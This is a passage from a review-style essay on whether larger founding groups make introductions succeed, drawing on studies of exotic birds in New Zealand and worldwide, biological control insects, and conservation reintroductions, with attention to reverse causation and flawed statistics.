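*Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds* (Veltman, Nee and Crawley, 1996) compared 79 species across 496 introductions. Species released more often and in larger numbers were more likely to establish. Species that migrate in their native range were less likely to establish than others released in similar numbers. Nee (2002) was surprised that biological differences between species explained so little.

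A year later, Rhys Green examined which features of the introductions affected their chances of success, in a study covered by Bird On!'s news report *Birds Introduced To New Zealand* (1997). For each species, Green used the largest number of birds released within a ten-year period rather than the total, and grouped the numbers into 2–10, 11–100 and more than 100. The grouping protects the result against small errors in the records, since 120 birds and 150 birds fall in the same group. He also found that the number released was the main influence on success.

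Duncan (1997), in *The role of competition and introduction effort in the success*, studied introduced passerines in four New Zealand districts separately to test whether competition affected their success. In Hawaii and on Saint Helena, introduced passerines had succeeded more often when fewer other introduced species were present, which ecologists took as strong evidence of competition. Duncan found the same pattern in New Zealand, but success also rose with the number of releases and the number of birds released. Birds that faced few competitors also tended to have been released in larger numbers, so the earlier studies, which lacked counts of the birds released, could easily have overestimated the effect of competition.

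The outcomes in the four districts must have been linked, so they are not four separate tests of whether the number of birds released matters. Of the 42 passerine species on Duncan's list, 15 succeeded somewhere in New Zealand, and 14 of those succeeded in all four districts. Only the common myna succeeded in one place and failed in others. If each species had an independent 50% chance in each district, only one in 15 of the species that succeeded anywhere would succeed in all four. The outcomes may have been linked because some species were suited to the whole country, because societies released the same species heavily everywhere, or because birds spread from one district to the next.

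### Did success lead to larger releases?

Michael Moulton, Wendell Cropper and their co-authors proposed that the societies released a species in large numbers because the first birds had done well, which reverses the cause and effect in the usual explanation.

The number of birds released could appear to predict success even if it had no effect. Suppose that every flock has 20 birds and a 50% chance of establishing, and that adding birds makes no difference. If a flock establishes, the society releases four more flocks. If it dies out, the society stops. The records will then show 100 birds for every success and 20 for every failure, and the number released will look like a perfect predictor. But if the society responds to failure by trying again, the failed species may end up with the larger totals. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the societies responded to success and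 failure.

There is some evidence that the societies released birds when they no longer needed to. From 1875, the Otago society moved birds that were common around Dunedin to other parts of its region, according to Pipek et al. Farmers also had little reason to wait years for a useful bird to spread from another district. Some later shipments may have been ordered before anyone knew how the first birds had fared, in which case the first birds' success could not have caused those shipments.

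In a 2011 re-analysis, Moulton and his co-authors tried to remove the surplus birds from the counts. For each successful species, they used the smallest number released in any of the four districts, since that number had evidently been enough, and for each failed species they used the largest. The difference in release numbers between successful and failed species mostly disappeared.

But this method would hide a real effect. Suppose a successful species had releases of 20, 60, 150 and 300 birds in the four districts, and a failed one had 5, 10, 15 and 40. The method compares 20 with 40, so the failed species appears to have had the larger release. It also assumes that a number that succeeded once is generally enough, but the release of 20 may have succeeded by luck. *Passerine introductions to New Zealand support a positive effect of propagule pressure* (Blackburn, Prowse and colleagues,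 2011) used a population model to show why the method misses the effect, and found a positive relationship by analysing the New Zealand data differently.

Two years later, Blackburn, Prowse and colleagues (2013), in *Propagule pressure as a driver of establishment success*, directly tested the reversed explanation, that early success had led to larger releases. They derived six predictions from it for the New Zealand passerines, and all six were false. They also found that the number of birds released still predicted success among species released only once. This is the most convincing reply, because later releases can't have inflated the totals for those species.

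### Is New Zealand a special case?

Critics also complain that too much of the evidence comes from New Zealand. Of 18 bird studies that supporters listed in 2009 as showing the effect, 13 included New Zealand birds. *Lessons from the establishment of exotic species* (2005), which combined the results of regional bird studies, found that features of the release, such as the number of birds, were the most consistent predictors of success. But combining studies adds less evidence than it seems to when many of them use the same records.

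Cassey and colleagues addressed this problem in their analysis of many kinds of organisms by grouping studies that used the same data. The average effect (Zr) was 0.74 (credible interval 0.48 to 0.99) for the New Zealand societies' birds and 0.47 (0.34 to 0.59) for all studies. Because the intervals overlap, they concluded that there was no evidence of a notably larger effect in New Zealand.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the two intervals overlap only between 0.48 and 0.59, and overlap doesn't show that two effects are equal. Taken at face value, the averages mean that the number of birds released accounts for about 40% of the variation in outcomes in New Zealand and 19% overall. The effect may well be stronger in New Zealand than elsewhere, perhaps because its societies released birds within a fairly narrow range of climates. But the evidence for an effect elsewhere is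 also good, so the general finding doesn't depend on New Zealand.

### How reliable are the numbers?

The 2011 re-analysis compared Veltman and colleagues' numbers with Duncan's and found differences for 26 of 42 species. Veltman and colleagues covered the whole country and Duncan only four districts, so their number should be the larger one wherever the two differ, but Duncan's was larger in half of the 26 cases. Most of the differences were small, though. When the numbers are sorted into Green's three groups, no differences remain among the successful species and five remain among the failures.

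The house sparrows of Wanganui show how large an error in the release records can be. In 1888 Walter Buller, a former secretary of the local society, recalled that it had advertised a reward for 100 pairs and that the introduction had been successful. Duncan counted this as 200 sparrows. But Buller had written 20 years earlier that the advertisement had brought in only four birds, which had nested. If people released no others there, the population grew from four founders rather than the 200 Duncan counted.

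The critics have also made mistakes. Pipek et al. agree that earlier researchers used inconsistent numbers for New Zealand, but they found that some birds Moulton and colleagues had assigned to the Otago region went to other parts of New Zealand or to other countries.

Random errors should generally hide a relationship rather than create one, as supporters of the effect reply, but some errors here are not random. Green left out 14 of the passerines on Duncan's list, and there was evidence that ten of these had never been released into the wild. If so, they had been transported but not introduced, and counting a few caged birds as a failed small release makes small releases look less successful than they were. The 2011 re-analysis found significantly larger numbers of birds for successes than for failures only when it used Duncan's longer list.

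Adding up releases over a large area causes a different problem. Suppose people release 100 birds in each of ten states, and the birds establish in only one. A list by country will show one success from 1,000 birds and omit the nine failures, which exaggerates the benefit of a large release. Real lists contain much larger sums. One worldwide data set includes a total of 4,114,235 common pheasants, but not the number of years over which people released them.

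### 832 releases and two opposite answers

The dispute continued with that worldwide data set, which Daniel Sol and colleagues had published in 2012. In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, Moulton and Cropper analysed the 832 releases of known size and concluded that the number of birds released had no significant effect on establishment. But when the 38 size classes in their table are combined into four, the success rate rises clearly with the number released.

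| Birds released | Releases | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

Moulton and Cropper point out that the first two rates do not differ significantly. But the first and third differ by 23 percentage points, which chance alone would almost never produce in samples of this size.

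They missed the effect because they calculated a success rate for each of the 38 classes and fitted a curve to those rates, evidently weighting every class equally. Equal weighting reproduces their result, and it means that the 227 releases of two to ten birds counted no more than a class with only four releases. Releases of 100 birds or fewer make up 64% of the data but only ten of the 38 classes. The 202 releases of 101 to 1,000 birds are spread over another 22 classes, with so few in each that the success rates vary widely by chance. One class has five successes in six releases, and another has two in seven.

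*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a direct reply, corrects this by accounting for the number of releases in each class. It also notes that Moulton and Cropper's graph shows an uncertainty range of almost 0% to 100% for the smallest class, when the correct range is 23% to 34%. The table below gives the results as changes in the odds of success.

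| Analysis | Change in odds for ten times as many birds | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 38 classes, equal weight | × 1.1 | No |
| 38 classes, weighted by number of releases | × 1.3 | Yes |
| 832 single releases | × 1.4 | Yes |
| 832 single releases, accounting for kind of bird and location | × 2.6 | Yes |

Moulton and Cropper had also analysed the single releases and found a significant positive effect. They dismissed it because the data mix so many species, places and periods. But sorting the releases by size doesn't help, since each size class contains the same mixture. Accounting for the kind of bird and the location at least partly addresses the problem and makes the effect stronger.

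Even the strongest result in the table is modest. A release ten times as large had 2.6 times the odds of success, which would raise a 28% chance to 50%. In the experiments that Cassey and colleagues analysed, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds by about 11. A weaker effect is to be expected for the birds, because they were released in many different places, including some where they had no chance of establishing, and the numbers released are less reliably known.

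### The smallest releases

Moulton and Cropper also looked separately at releases of two to ten birds, reasoning that the number released should matter most when it is very small. They found no trend in the success rate. Pairs succeeded in 18 of 67 cases (27%), and groups of ten in four of 17 (24%).

According to the reply, the range is too narrow to reveal much, and success often stays low until the founding group is larger. The effect is significant when the range extends to 49 birds. The objection is fair, but a 27% success rate for pairs of birds is surprisingly high, given that one cat could kill both.

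The records may be at fault here.

 

Many failed pairs probably went unrecorded, and some successful pairs may have been joined by additional birds that nobody counted. Either error would make tiny releases look more successful than they were and flatten the trend Moulton and Cropper were looking for.

### Game birds and the largest releases

The success rate falls from 51% to 40% for releases of more than 1,000 birds, even though larger releases would be expected to do better. Game birds are the likely reason. Pheasants, partridges and their relatives account for about half of the 832 releases, and five of these species account for 280. People released game birds in larger numbers than other birds, but game birds were less likely to establish from a release of any given size.

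An invented example shows how the mix of species can hide part of the effect of release size. Suppose that small releases of songbirds succeed 30% of the time and large ones 60%, while the rates for game birds are 10% and 40%. In both groups, a large release adds 30 percentage points. Now suppose that songbirds make up 80 of 100 small releases but only 10 of 100 large ones. The overall success rate is then 26% for small releases and 42% for large ones, a rise of 16 points. If the gap between the two groups' success rates were wider, the overall rate could fall even though larger releases did better in both groups.

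The decline above 1,000 birds is also uneven. In the four classes centred between about 1,050 and 2,160 birds, only five of 35 releases succeeded, while in the two classes above those, 33 of 60 did. It is hard to see why releases of 1,700 birds would fail more often than releases of either 200 or 5,000. A more plausible explanation is that people repeatedly released a few unsuitable species.

Game birds also matter to the reverse-causation dispute, because managers often released more of them into established populations to please hunters. If these extra releases explained the link between the number of birds released and success, leaving out game birds should weaken it. In the reply's analysis, the link remains strong without them, and releasing ten times as many birds multiplies the odds of success by about 3.4.

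### The kind of bird

For a 2012 study, Sol and his colleagues compiled data on more than 2,700 introductions to find out which life histories help a bird to establish. Most of the introductions had no count of the birds released. In *Los secretos para ser una espècie invasora de éxito*, a summary of the study, Sol, Maspons and colleagues argue that recognizing likely invaders would help governments regulate the trade in exotic species.

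Sol and colleagues found that successful birds generally put future breeding ahead of current breeding. These birds spread their reproduction over many attempts, so each brood is a small part of their lifetime output. *Brain Size and Life History Interact to Predict Urban Tolerance in Birds* explains that a bird can do this either by living a long time or by breeding several times in a season. Sol and colleagues also found that fast population growth helps in some circumstances, though less generally than New Zealand's farmers evidently hoped.

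Suppose the females of two species each raise six young in a lifetime, but one species raises all six in a single year and the other raises one a year for six years. If a drought kills every chick in the first year after release, the first species loses its whole next generation, while the second loses a sixth of it. The second can also skip breeding in a bad year and save its energy for a better one. In an unfamiliar country, where the birds may need time to find food and safe nest sites, being able to wait could be worth more than a large first brood.

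The example is consistent with the simulations in which lifetime reproduction mattered most, because both species have the same lifetime total, but it shows that other factors matter too. The advantage does not extend to all animals, since successful introduced mammals tend to have large and frequent litters.

Mammals also needed fewer founders than birds in New Zealand. *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions* (2001) found that hoofed mammals such as deer were much more likely to establish than birds released in equal numbers. The same number of founders may therefore give one group a much better chance of establishing than another.

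### The place

Even enormous releases fail in the wrong place. People released 85,000 chukars, a kind of partridge, in Minnesota, but the species did not establish there or in any eastern state. Common pheasants failed in nine south-eastern states no matter how many birds people released. Moulton and Cropper report that 13 of 17 game bird species failed everywhere in the continental United States, but ten of those 13 succeeded elsewhere in the world.

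Success rates in the worldwide data also differ between the four places with the most releases: 53% in Hawaii, 40% in New Zealand, 36% in Australia and 28% in the United States. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the place and how much to the birds released there. About three-quarters of the American releases were game birds, compared with about a quarter in New Zealand. But game birds were also the majority in Hawaii, which had the highest success rate, so the share of game birds can't explain the whole difference.

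A 2019 study led by David Redding examined location in more detail. As co-author Tim Blackburn describes in *What makes a successful alien introduction?*, the team combined a catalogue of more than 4,000 bird introductions with data on the climate, weather and other species at each site. Both sides of the dispute cite the result in their favour. Moulton and Cropper stress that location and the presence of other non-native species were the main determinants of success, and that the number released came second. The reply cites the finding that the number released explained more variation than any other single variable.

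Both descriptions can be correct, because location includes many variables. Suppose five features of a site each explain 6% of the variation in success, and the number of birds released explains 12%. The number released is then the strongest single predictor, but the five features together explain 30%.

Moulton and Cropper suspect that the study still overstates the effect of numbers, because it added repeated releases together and about a fifth of the 1,530 records they refer to were game birds. However, the reply's analysis of the 832 releases gives a similar ranking. In that analysis, the number of birds released accounts for about 12.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the birds' family and the country account for another 35.5%, leaving roughly half unexplained.

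## How often do biological control agents establish?

About a third of the insects released against insect pests establish, compared with nearly two-thirds of the organisms released against weeds. Field experiments on two kinds of weed agent show that colonies from larger releases are more likely to last. But a larger release can't protect a colony if someone destroys the site.

Classical biological control is the release of a pest's natural enemies from its home region, in the hope that they will form a lasting population and keep the pest down. According to Schwarzländer and colleagues, people mistakenly brought a cochineal insect from Brazil to India in 1795 to make dye. In 1836 people moved it from northern to southern India to attack a prickly pear cactus, in the earliest known case of classical biological control against a weed.

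These releases are a useful test of establishment because their records are less prone to survivorship bias than most. But staff pick the agent, try to match its climate, and put it on or near its food, whereas a stowaway beetle may come out of a crate in midwinter, miles from any plant it can eat. So we should expect agents to establish more often than accidental arrivals of similar insects.

The choice of agent can also make establishment less likely. Weed programmes select insects that eat little besides the target weed, to protect crops and native plants. These insects can live in fewer places than an accidentally introduced insect with a broad diet.

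### Insects against insects

The largest archive of these releases is BIOCAT, a database that David and Annette Greathead built from published records. One introduction in BIOCAT means one agent species in one country, dated by the first year of release. The version to 2010 covers 6,158 introductions of 2,384 kinds of insect against 588 pest species in 148 countries. Of these introductions, 2,007 (32.6%) led to a permanent population.

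Earlier reviews had reached similar figures. *Biological Control Opportunities Making introductions more effective*, a review from the 1990s, cites Hall and Ehler's 1979 study and two later ones as finding that two-thirds to three-quarters of the insects and related animals introduced to control insect pests had failed.

The BIOCAT rate could be too low, because introductions with unknown outcomes are included in the total but never counted as successes. For agents released against certain leaf-mining flies, about 30% of outcomes are unknown. If the same share were unknown across the whole database, the rate among introductions with a known outcome would be about 47%. The BIOCAT rate could also be too high, because researchers probably publish successes more readily than failures, and we don't know which error is larger.

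The rate has changed over time. It fell slowly between the 1910s and the 1940s, and was poor in the 1950s, when many programmes released almost any natural enemy they could get. It then rose steadily, and more than half of the introductions made in the 1990s established. Meanwhile the number of introductions fell, as rules became stricter and researchers studied each candidate for longer. Better choice of natural enemies probably explains much of the rise, though better releases may have helped too. The 33% average covers very different practices, so it is not a fixed property of insects.

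Beirne (1985), in *Avoidable obstacles to colonization in classical biological control of insects*, blamed most failures on release programmes that handled agents in ways that reduced their numbers, damaged their health, or left them less able to find their targets or survive in the field. If he was right, many of these failures are weak evidence about whether the species could have lived there. The recorded size of a release also overstates its effective size when many of the insects arrive in poor condition.

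### Why weed agents do better

In the world catalogue of weed agents, 63.2% of releases established overall, but only 37.5% of those before 1900 did. Since 1900, the rate by decade has ranged from 54% to 77%. Analyses of earlier editions of the catalogue found that between 52% and 65% of releases established, so there is little sign of the long improvement seen in BIOCAT. Weyl, Hinz and colleagues (2024) looked for traits of agents and weeds associated with establishment, but they used the same edition of the catalogue, which ends in 2012.

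Deliberate release in large numbers, the usual explanation for the success of weed agents, can't by itself account for the gap. People also release the enemies of insect pests deliberately, and neither overall rate is adjusted for the number of individuals released.

One likely reason is that weed programmes select agents more carefully. They must show that a plant-eating insect won't attack crops, which takes years of testing and discourages speculative releases. Dividing the number of agent species by the number of targets gives 2.7 agents per weed and 4.1 per insect pest. This ratio is only a rough measure of selectivity, since some pests may have more natural enemies to try.

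Food is probably another reason. A stand of weeds stays in place and often covers a large area. An insect pest may be scattered, or at the right life stage for only a few weeks, and its enemies have to keep finding it. Farmers may also spray or plough the field.

Many enemies of insect pests are parasitoids, wasps or flies whose young develop inside another insect and kill it. Parasitoids can have particular trouble when their numbers are low. The National Academies describe work by Hopper and Roush on parasitoids that disperse after release and then fail to find mates. In many wasps, an unmated female can still lay eggs, but they produce only males. Suppose half the females in a new population mate and have equal numbers of sons and daughters, while the rest have only sons. If all broods are the same size, only a quarter of the next generation will be female, which leaves plenty of males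 but few females to lay eggs. Hopper and Roush's models suggested that this Allee effect limited establishment more than bad weather or a lack of genetic variation did.

Only 35% of weed agent releases in the Caribbean established, the lowest rate of any region in the catalogue, even though many of the agents had already succeeded in other countries.

### Established agents may not control the pest

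An agent can establish and still have no useful effect. The comparison below uses the strictest category in each archive, which is substantial or complete control in BIOCAT and heavy impact in the weed catalogue. Both mean that people need little or no other control, at least in most places.

| | Insects against insect pests | Agents against weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions or releases | 6,158 | 1,555 |
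| Established | 2,007 (33%) | 982 (63%) |
| Strong control, as a share of those established | 620 of 2,007 (31%) | 225 of 940 (24%) |
| Strong control, as a share of all | 10% | 14% |

The third row leaves out 42 weed releases that were too recent to judge. Weed agents are nearly twice as likely to establish, but once established they are no more likely to bring the target under strong control. Different people made the judgements in the two archives, so the gap between 31% and 24% may mean little.

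Weed control looks much more successful under looser definitions. Schwarzländer and colleagues count a weed as controlled if any release had at least a medium or variable impact, and by that measure 115 of 175 target weeds (66%) were controlled somewhere. Seehausen and colleagues (2021) cite 29% for insect pests, but under a definition that requires at least substantial control.

A higher establishment rate can even go with weaker control. Mites had one of the highest establishment rates of any group of weed agents, 22 of 28 releases, but none of those releases had a heavy impact. The Caribbean had the lowest establishment rate of any region but the highest share of established releases with a heavy impact. Many of the targets there were cacti or water weeds, which are unusually easy to control biologically.

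A few species can also dominate the totals. Hall, Ehler and Bisabri-Ershadi (1980), in *Rate of success in classical biological control of arthropods*, warned that one ladybird, *Rodolia cardinalis*, accounted for a disproportionate number of the complete successes, all against the same scale insect. Those successes are not a good reason to expect the same from a new ladybird released against a different pest.

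### Leaf beetles on purple loosestrife

The archives can't show what would have happened if people had released more or fewer insects. Grevstad (1999) tested this in *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions* with two European leaf beetles, *Galerucella calmariensis* and *Galerucella pusilla*. Both were new to North America, where programmes were releasing them to control purple loosestrife, a European plant that fills wetlands.

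Grevstad released the beetles at 36 sites across central New York State, in groups of 20, 60, 180 or 540, and counted them over the next three years. In both species, larger groups were more likely to establish. Because Grevstad set the group sizes in advance, reverse causation can't explain the result.

Populations that started larger also grew faster, which suggests that an Allee effect or inbreeding slowed the growth of small ones. If chance births and deaths were the only danger, more of the small groups would die out, but the survivors' growth would offset those losses, so a beetle in a group of 20 would leave as many offspring on average as one in a group of 540. However, a few beetles in a large marsh are easy to miss, which could make small populations look worse than they were.

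Grevstad then released 20 single females, each carrying fertilized eggs, to see whether one insect could found a population. One of them did, and her descendants were still there three generations later. With only 20 trials, this 5% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Still, the one success shows that founding a population doesn't require a fixed minimum of, say, ten beetles. A mated female doesn't need to find a partner, but her offspring can mate only with their siblings.

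*Establishment of insect biological control agents from Europe against Lythrum salicaria* describes earlier releases of the same beetles in ten US states and six Canadian provinces in 1992 and 1993. Beetles established at every 1992 site, regardless of the release method or which of two German populations they came from. In cages, survival was higher in groups of 600 than in groups of 200. The number released could therefore affect survival without changing whether a population established, probably because even the smaller groups were large enough.

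Yeates, Schooler and colleagues (2012), in *Biological control as an invasion process*, found that disturbance as well as propagule pressure affected the success of the loosestrife agents. Three years is also a short time to judge whether a population will last. *From ecological menace to roadside attraction* reports on 33 wetlands in New York State that researchers followed for up to 28 years, and concludes that the control programme succeeded. That programme also used two weevils, so its success can't be attributed to the leaf beetles alone.

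The number of insects released matters for more than leaf beetles. In *French wasps in the New World*, Fauvergue and Hopper (2009) also used experimental releases and found an Allee effect in a parasitoid wasp. They noted that many studies link larger releases with success, but few had tested for an Allee effect by experiment. Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021) have since run such a test with a biological control agent in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects on invasion*.

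### Psyllids on broom

In New Zealand, Jane Memmott and her colleagues followed much smaller releases for longer, and published the results in 2005. They made 55 releases of a psyllid, a tiny sap-sucking insect that attacks the European shrub broom, along a 135 km line.

| Psyllids in each release | Number of releases | Total psyllids |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
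| 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 270 | 5 | 1,350 |

Six years later, psyllids were still present at 22 of the 55 sites (40%). Larger releases were more likely to establish, but release size mattered only in the first year, when most colonies shrank. Colonies that survived that year had a 96% chance of surviving afterwards, as long as nobody destroyed the site. Even some releases of two and four psyllids survived for five years.

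The colonies' risk of dying out naturally was high at first and then fell steeply, but their risk of losing their site stayed about the same throughout the experiment. A bulldozer that clears a patch of broom will destroy the psyllid colony living there, whatever its size.

If 5% of sites were destroyed each year, about a quarter would be gone after six years, however many psyllids each had received. A success rate that combined those losses with early failures would understate how well the insects could live at the sites. It would also make release size look less important, because the site losses would be spread across releases of every size.

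After the first year, the surviving colonies grew exponentially. Growth from a low start is enough to explain why the small ones seemed to take longer to start growing. A colony that begins with two insects must double nine times to reach 1,000, while one that begins with 270 must double only twice. An inspector who came after two years could easily judge a small colony a failure even though it was growing well.

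### A few large releases or many small ones?

An agency often has a fixed stock of insects and must decide how to divide it among sites. As calculated earlier, dividing it helps when sites vary independently and hurts when it puts each group below an Allee threshold. The psyllid experiment gives an idea of how this works in the field.

The five largest releases used half of all the psyllids and could have produced at most five colonies. At least 17 of the 22 surviving colonies must therefore have come from the other half. The releases of 90 could have produced at most ten of those, so at least seven colonies came from releases of 30 or fewer. Those small releases used 460 of the 2,710 psyllids, so they produced at least 15 colonies per 1,000 psyllids, compared with fewer than four for the largest releases. The advantage would be smaller if psyllids from strong colonies had spread to sites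 where small releases had failed.

Splitting a stock of insects into three equal groups produces more colonies on average if each smaller group has more than a third of the full stock's chance of establishing. If 540 leaf beetles released together are almost certain to establish, groups of 180 need only a 34% chance each to be the better choice. Groups of 20 need about a 4% chance, because 540 beetles make 27 such groups. In Grevstad's experiment, one female in 20 founded a population alone, so groups of 20 may well exceed 4%, though the small number of trials makes this uncertain.

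Grevstad's simulations, which the National Academies summarize, show when this advice changes. A single large release did best with an Allee effect and fairly steady conditions, while many small releases did best when conditions were highly variable. An Allee effect and a variable environment together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, because a few bad years could push even a large colony below the threshold.

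The simulations also suggested that chance births and deaths rarely prevent establishment if each insect even slightly more than replaces itself, but this understates the risk for the smallest releases. By the formula for independent founders, a release of ten insects that leave 1.1 offspring each on average has a 39% chance of dying out.

An agency rarely knows the threshold release size for a new agent, so it makes sense to begin with several moderate releases and a few smaller ones, spread across sites so that a single flood or road crew can't destroy them all. After the first year, staff will know which sizes are too small. For an insect like the broom psyllid, they can then start new colonies from the ones that survived, so the first shipment doesn't have to be divided perfectly.

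## How many founders do conservation reintroductions need?

For land vertebrates as a whole, the chance of success rises with the number of animals released, up to about 20 to 50, and then largely levels off. Amphibian and plant projects often need hundreds or thousands of founders, partly because people release tadpoles, seeds or seedlings, most of which die young. These figures are averages over very different projects, and extra founders do little good if whatever wiped out the original population is still there.

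The IUCN, an international conservation body, uses the term conservation translocation for moving organisms to benefit a population, species or ecosystem. A reintroduction returns a species to part of its native range where it has died out, and a reinforcement adds individuals to a population that still exists. Both take place inside the native range, so neither is an introduction in the sense used so far, but small founding groups face the same dangers. A reintroduced species once lived at the site, so the climate probably suits it, and staff try to keep the animals alive. But whatever caused the species to die out there may still be present, and few founders are available when a species is rare.

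### Game animals and threatened species

In *Translocation as a species conservation tool* (1989), Griffith, Scott and colleagues surveyed releases of native birds and mammals in North America, Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand between 1973 and 1986. They counted a translocation as successful if it produced a self-sustaining population. Translocations of game species succeeded 86% of the time, and those of threatened, endangered or sensitive species 46%. Most projects were small, with 46% releasing 30 or fewer animals and 72% releasing 75 or fewer.

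Five factors were enough to classify 81% of outcomes correctly: habitat quality, the site's position in the species' range, the number of animals released, programme length and how fast the species breeds.

*Avian and Mammalian Translocations* (Wolf, Griffith and colleagues, 1996) followed up the same 421 programmes in 1993. The success rate for birds had risen only slightly, from 63% to 67%, according to Conservation Evidence's summary of the study.

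*Predictors of avian and mammalian translocation success*, a second reanalysis by Wolf, Garland and Griffith, addressed the problem that related species tend to behave alike. Of the 181 programmes in the data, 35 moved wild turkeys. If turkeys do well for reasons specific to their species, those programmes are not 35 independent tests. After the team accounted for relatedness, three factors still predicted success: good habitat, a site in the core of the species' historical range, and a larger number of animals. The difference in success between game and threatened species was no longer significant, so it may have reflected which species people moved more than their legal status.

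In the team's simplest model, releasing ten times as many animals multiplied the odds of success by about 12 at sites outside the core of the range, but only by about three inside it. The difference was not significant, and it reversed once the team accounted for relatedness, although it would make sense for numbers to matter more in marginal places.

### Where the returns level off

In *An assessment of the published results of animal relocations*, Fischer and Lindenmayer (2000) reviewed 180 case studies and found that reintroductions appeared more successful when people released more than 100 animals. This doesn't mean a project needs 100. Suppose the success rate is 40% for releases of ten animals and 70% for releases of 50 or more. Releases above 100 will then do better on average than releases below 100, even though releasing more than 50 animals doesn't improve the success rate.

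In *Lessons from a century of conservation translocations*, Morris, Brook and colleagues compared success with the number of animals released in 257 translocations of land vertebrates with clear outcomes. Success rose up to about 20 to 50 animals and changed little after that. It may have fallen slightly above a few hundred, though few releases were that large. Morris and colleagues suggest that some of the biggest releases went to places with poor habitat or introduced predators. They also warn against treating 20 to 50 as the ideal number for any given species.

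Amphibians seem to need far more. Germano and Bishop's *Suitability of Amphibians and Reptiles for Translocation* reports that the amphibian projects that released over 1,000 individuals were the most successful. But 71% of the amphibian projects released eggs, larvae or newly metamorphosed animals. If one tadpole in 100 lives to breed, releasing 1,000 tadpoles adds only about ten breeding adults. The groups were also uneven in size, with 23 projects releasing more than 1,000 individuals and only three releasing fewer than 100. Among reptiles, which people usually release as juveniles or adults, the number released made no significant difference. But there were only 47 reptile projects, many with unknown outcomes, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

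For plants, the number of founders needed depends heavily on their life stage. *Current state of plant conservation translocations across Europe* (Godefroid, Lacquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a viable new population of the North American thistle *Cirsium pitcheri* would take more than 400 year-old plants, 1,600 seedlings or 250,000 seeds. By that estimate, each year-old plant is equivalent to about 625 seeds. The paper also cites an Australian analysis in which using at least 500 plants improved the chance of a viable population, provided that new plants came up. Of the European translocations, 52% used fewer than 100 plants, and only 14% used 500 or more.

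### Wild or captive founders

Griffith et al. and Fischer and Lindenmayer both found that wild-caught animals did better than captive-bred ones. *Use of wild–caught individuals as a key factor for success* (2016), a survey of conservation services in three Spanish regions, supports this finding. Captive-bred mammals may lose behaviour they need in the wild. Germano and Bishop found no such difference in amphibians, which do not learn from their parents.

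Wolf, Garland and Griffith also tested the animals' origin but did not keep it in their models. The test was weak because only 24 of the 181 programmes relied entirely on captive-bred animals. Morris and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of reported success with captive-bred animals (76%) than with wild ones (70%). But in the smaller set of projects with population counts, wild-caught groups grew on average while captive-bred groups shrank.

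A breeding centre can keep sending animals for years, so a release site may have plenty of animals even if deaths exceed births. This could explain why captive-bred releases are reported favourably despite poor growth in the counts, though the growth figures varied so widely that the difference may not be reliable.

### What conservationists count as success

Project staff use the word "success" for very different outcomes. Morris and colleagues checked which outcomes staff had reported to the IUCN as successes. About a quarter were viable populations and another quarter were growing ones. In 29% the animals had reproduced, and in 10% the only achievement was that many of them had survived at first.

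How partial successes are counted matters even more. Staff rated 109 of these IUCN projects successful or highly successful, 70 partially successful and nine failures. Morris and colleagues left out the partial successes, which gives a success rate of 92%. Counting them as failures would give 58%.

Godefroid (2021) quotes a much stricter definition for plants, by Primack and Drayton, which requires a reintroduced population to be expanding and producing a second and third generation unaided. Few European plant translocations would meet it. Of the people who reported on them, 78% had seen flowers or fruit and 44% had seen a second generation, but only 28% of the populations seemed self-sustaining. Another 47% of the populations had not lasted more than five years.

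Early results can therefore be badly misleading. Drayton and Primack planted eight perennial species in two reserves near Boston in 1994 and 1995, and published the success rates in 2000. Fifteen years after planting, almost all the populations they had reported were gone (*Success Rates for Reintroductions of Eight Perennial Species after Fifteen Years*, 2012).

Animal populations also need long monitoring. Germano and Bishop estimated that many amphibian and reptile programmes take 15 to 20 years to judge reliably. In Wolf, Garland and Griffith's data, the average population had not outlasted the maximum lifespan of its species, so some "self-sustaining" populations could have included the original animals. Berger-Tal (2020) reviewed 293 animal case studies and found that monitoring after release was the most common difficulty, according to The Wildlife Society's *Could past mistakes guide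 future reintroductions*.

Failed reintroductions, like failed introductions, go unpublished. In a 2011 review of 249 plant reintroductions worldwide, Godefroid and her co-authors found an average survival rate of 78% in the published literature, but only 33% among projects reported in response to their questionnaire.

### Has success improved?

The reported rates have risen, partly because of how reviewers treat unknown outcomes. The third row of the table gives figures from a review by Bubac and colleagues, which *Recruitment of Captive‐Reared Florida Grasshopper Sparrows After Translocation* (2025) cites.

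| Review | Succeeded | Failed | Unknown | Success among known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Lindenmayer, reintroductions | 26% | 27% | 47% | 49% |
| Germano and Bishop, amphibians and reptiles | 42% | 28% | 29% | 60% |
| Bubac and colleagues | 54% | 21% | 25% | 72% |
| Morris and colleagues, land vertebrates | 72% | 28% | Left out | 72% |

The success rate roughly doubles from the first row to the third, from 26% to 54%, but it rises by only about half when only known outcomes are counted. The reviews cover different organisms and use different definitions, so even this smaller rise may not reflect better practice.

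In *Relocation, repatriation, and translocation of amphibians and reptiles* (1991), Dodd and Seigel found a success rate of only 19% and argued that people should stop treating such projects as accepted conservation practice. Germano and Bishop's later rate is about double that.

In their data, Morris and colleagues found that success rose from around 50% in the early 1980s to around 75% by about 1990 and may have stayed there since. Better technique could explain this, as could safer choices of project, since releases outside the known range became rarer. Larger releases can't be the reason, because the number of animals per project did not increase. But population growth did not improve over time, and Morris and colleagues accept that project staff may have become more generous in what they call a success. The New Zealand Department of Conservation still puts the failure rate at about 40%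 to 60%.

### Do larger releases cause the success?

None of these reviews is based on an experiment. Managers choose how many animals to release, and they have reasons to release more where the prospects are good. A common species can supply more founders, and a funder will pay more readily for a promising site. Early results can also affect how many more animals people release, as with the settlers' birds in New Zealand.

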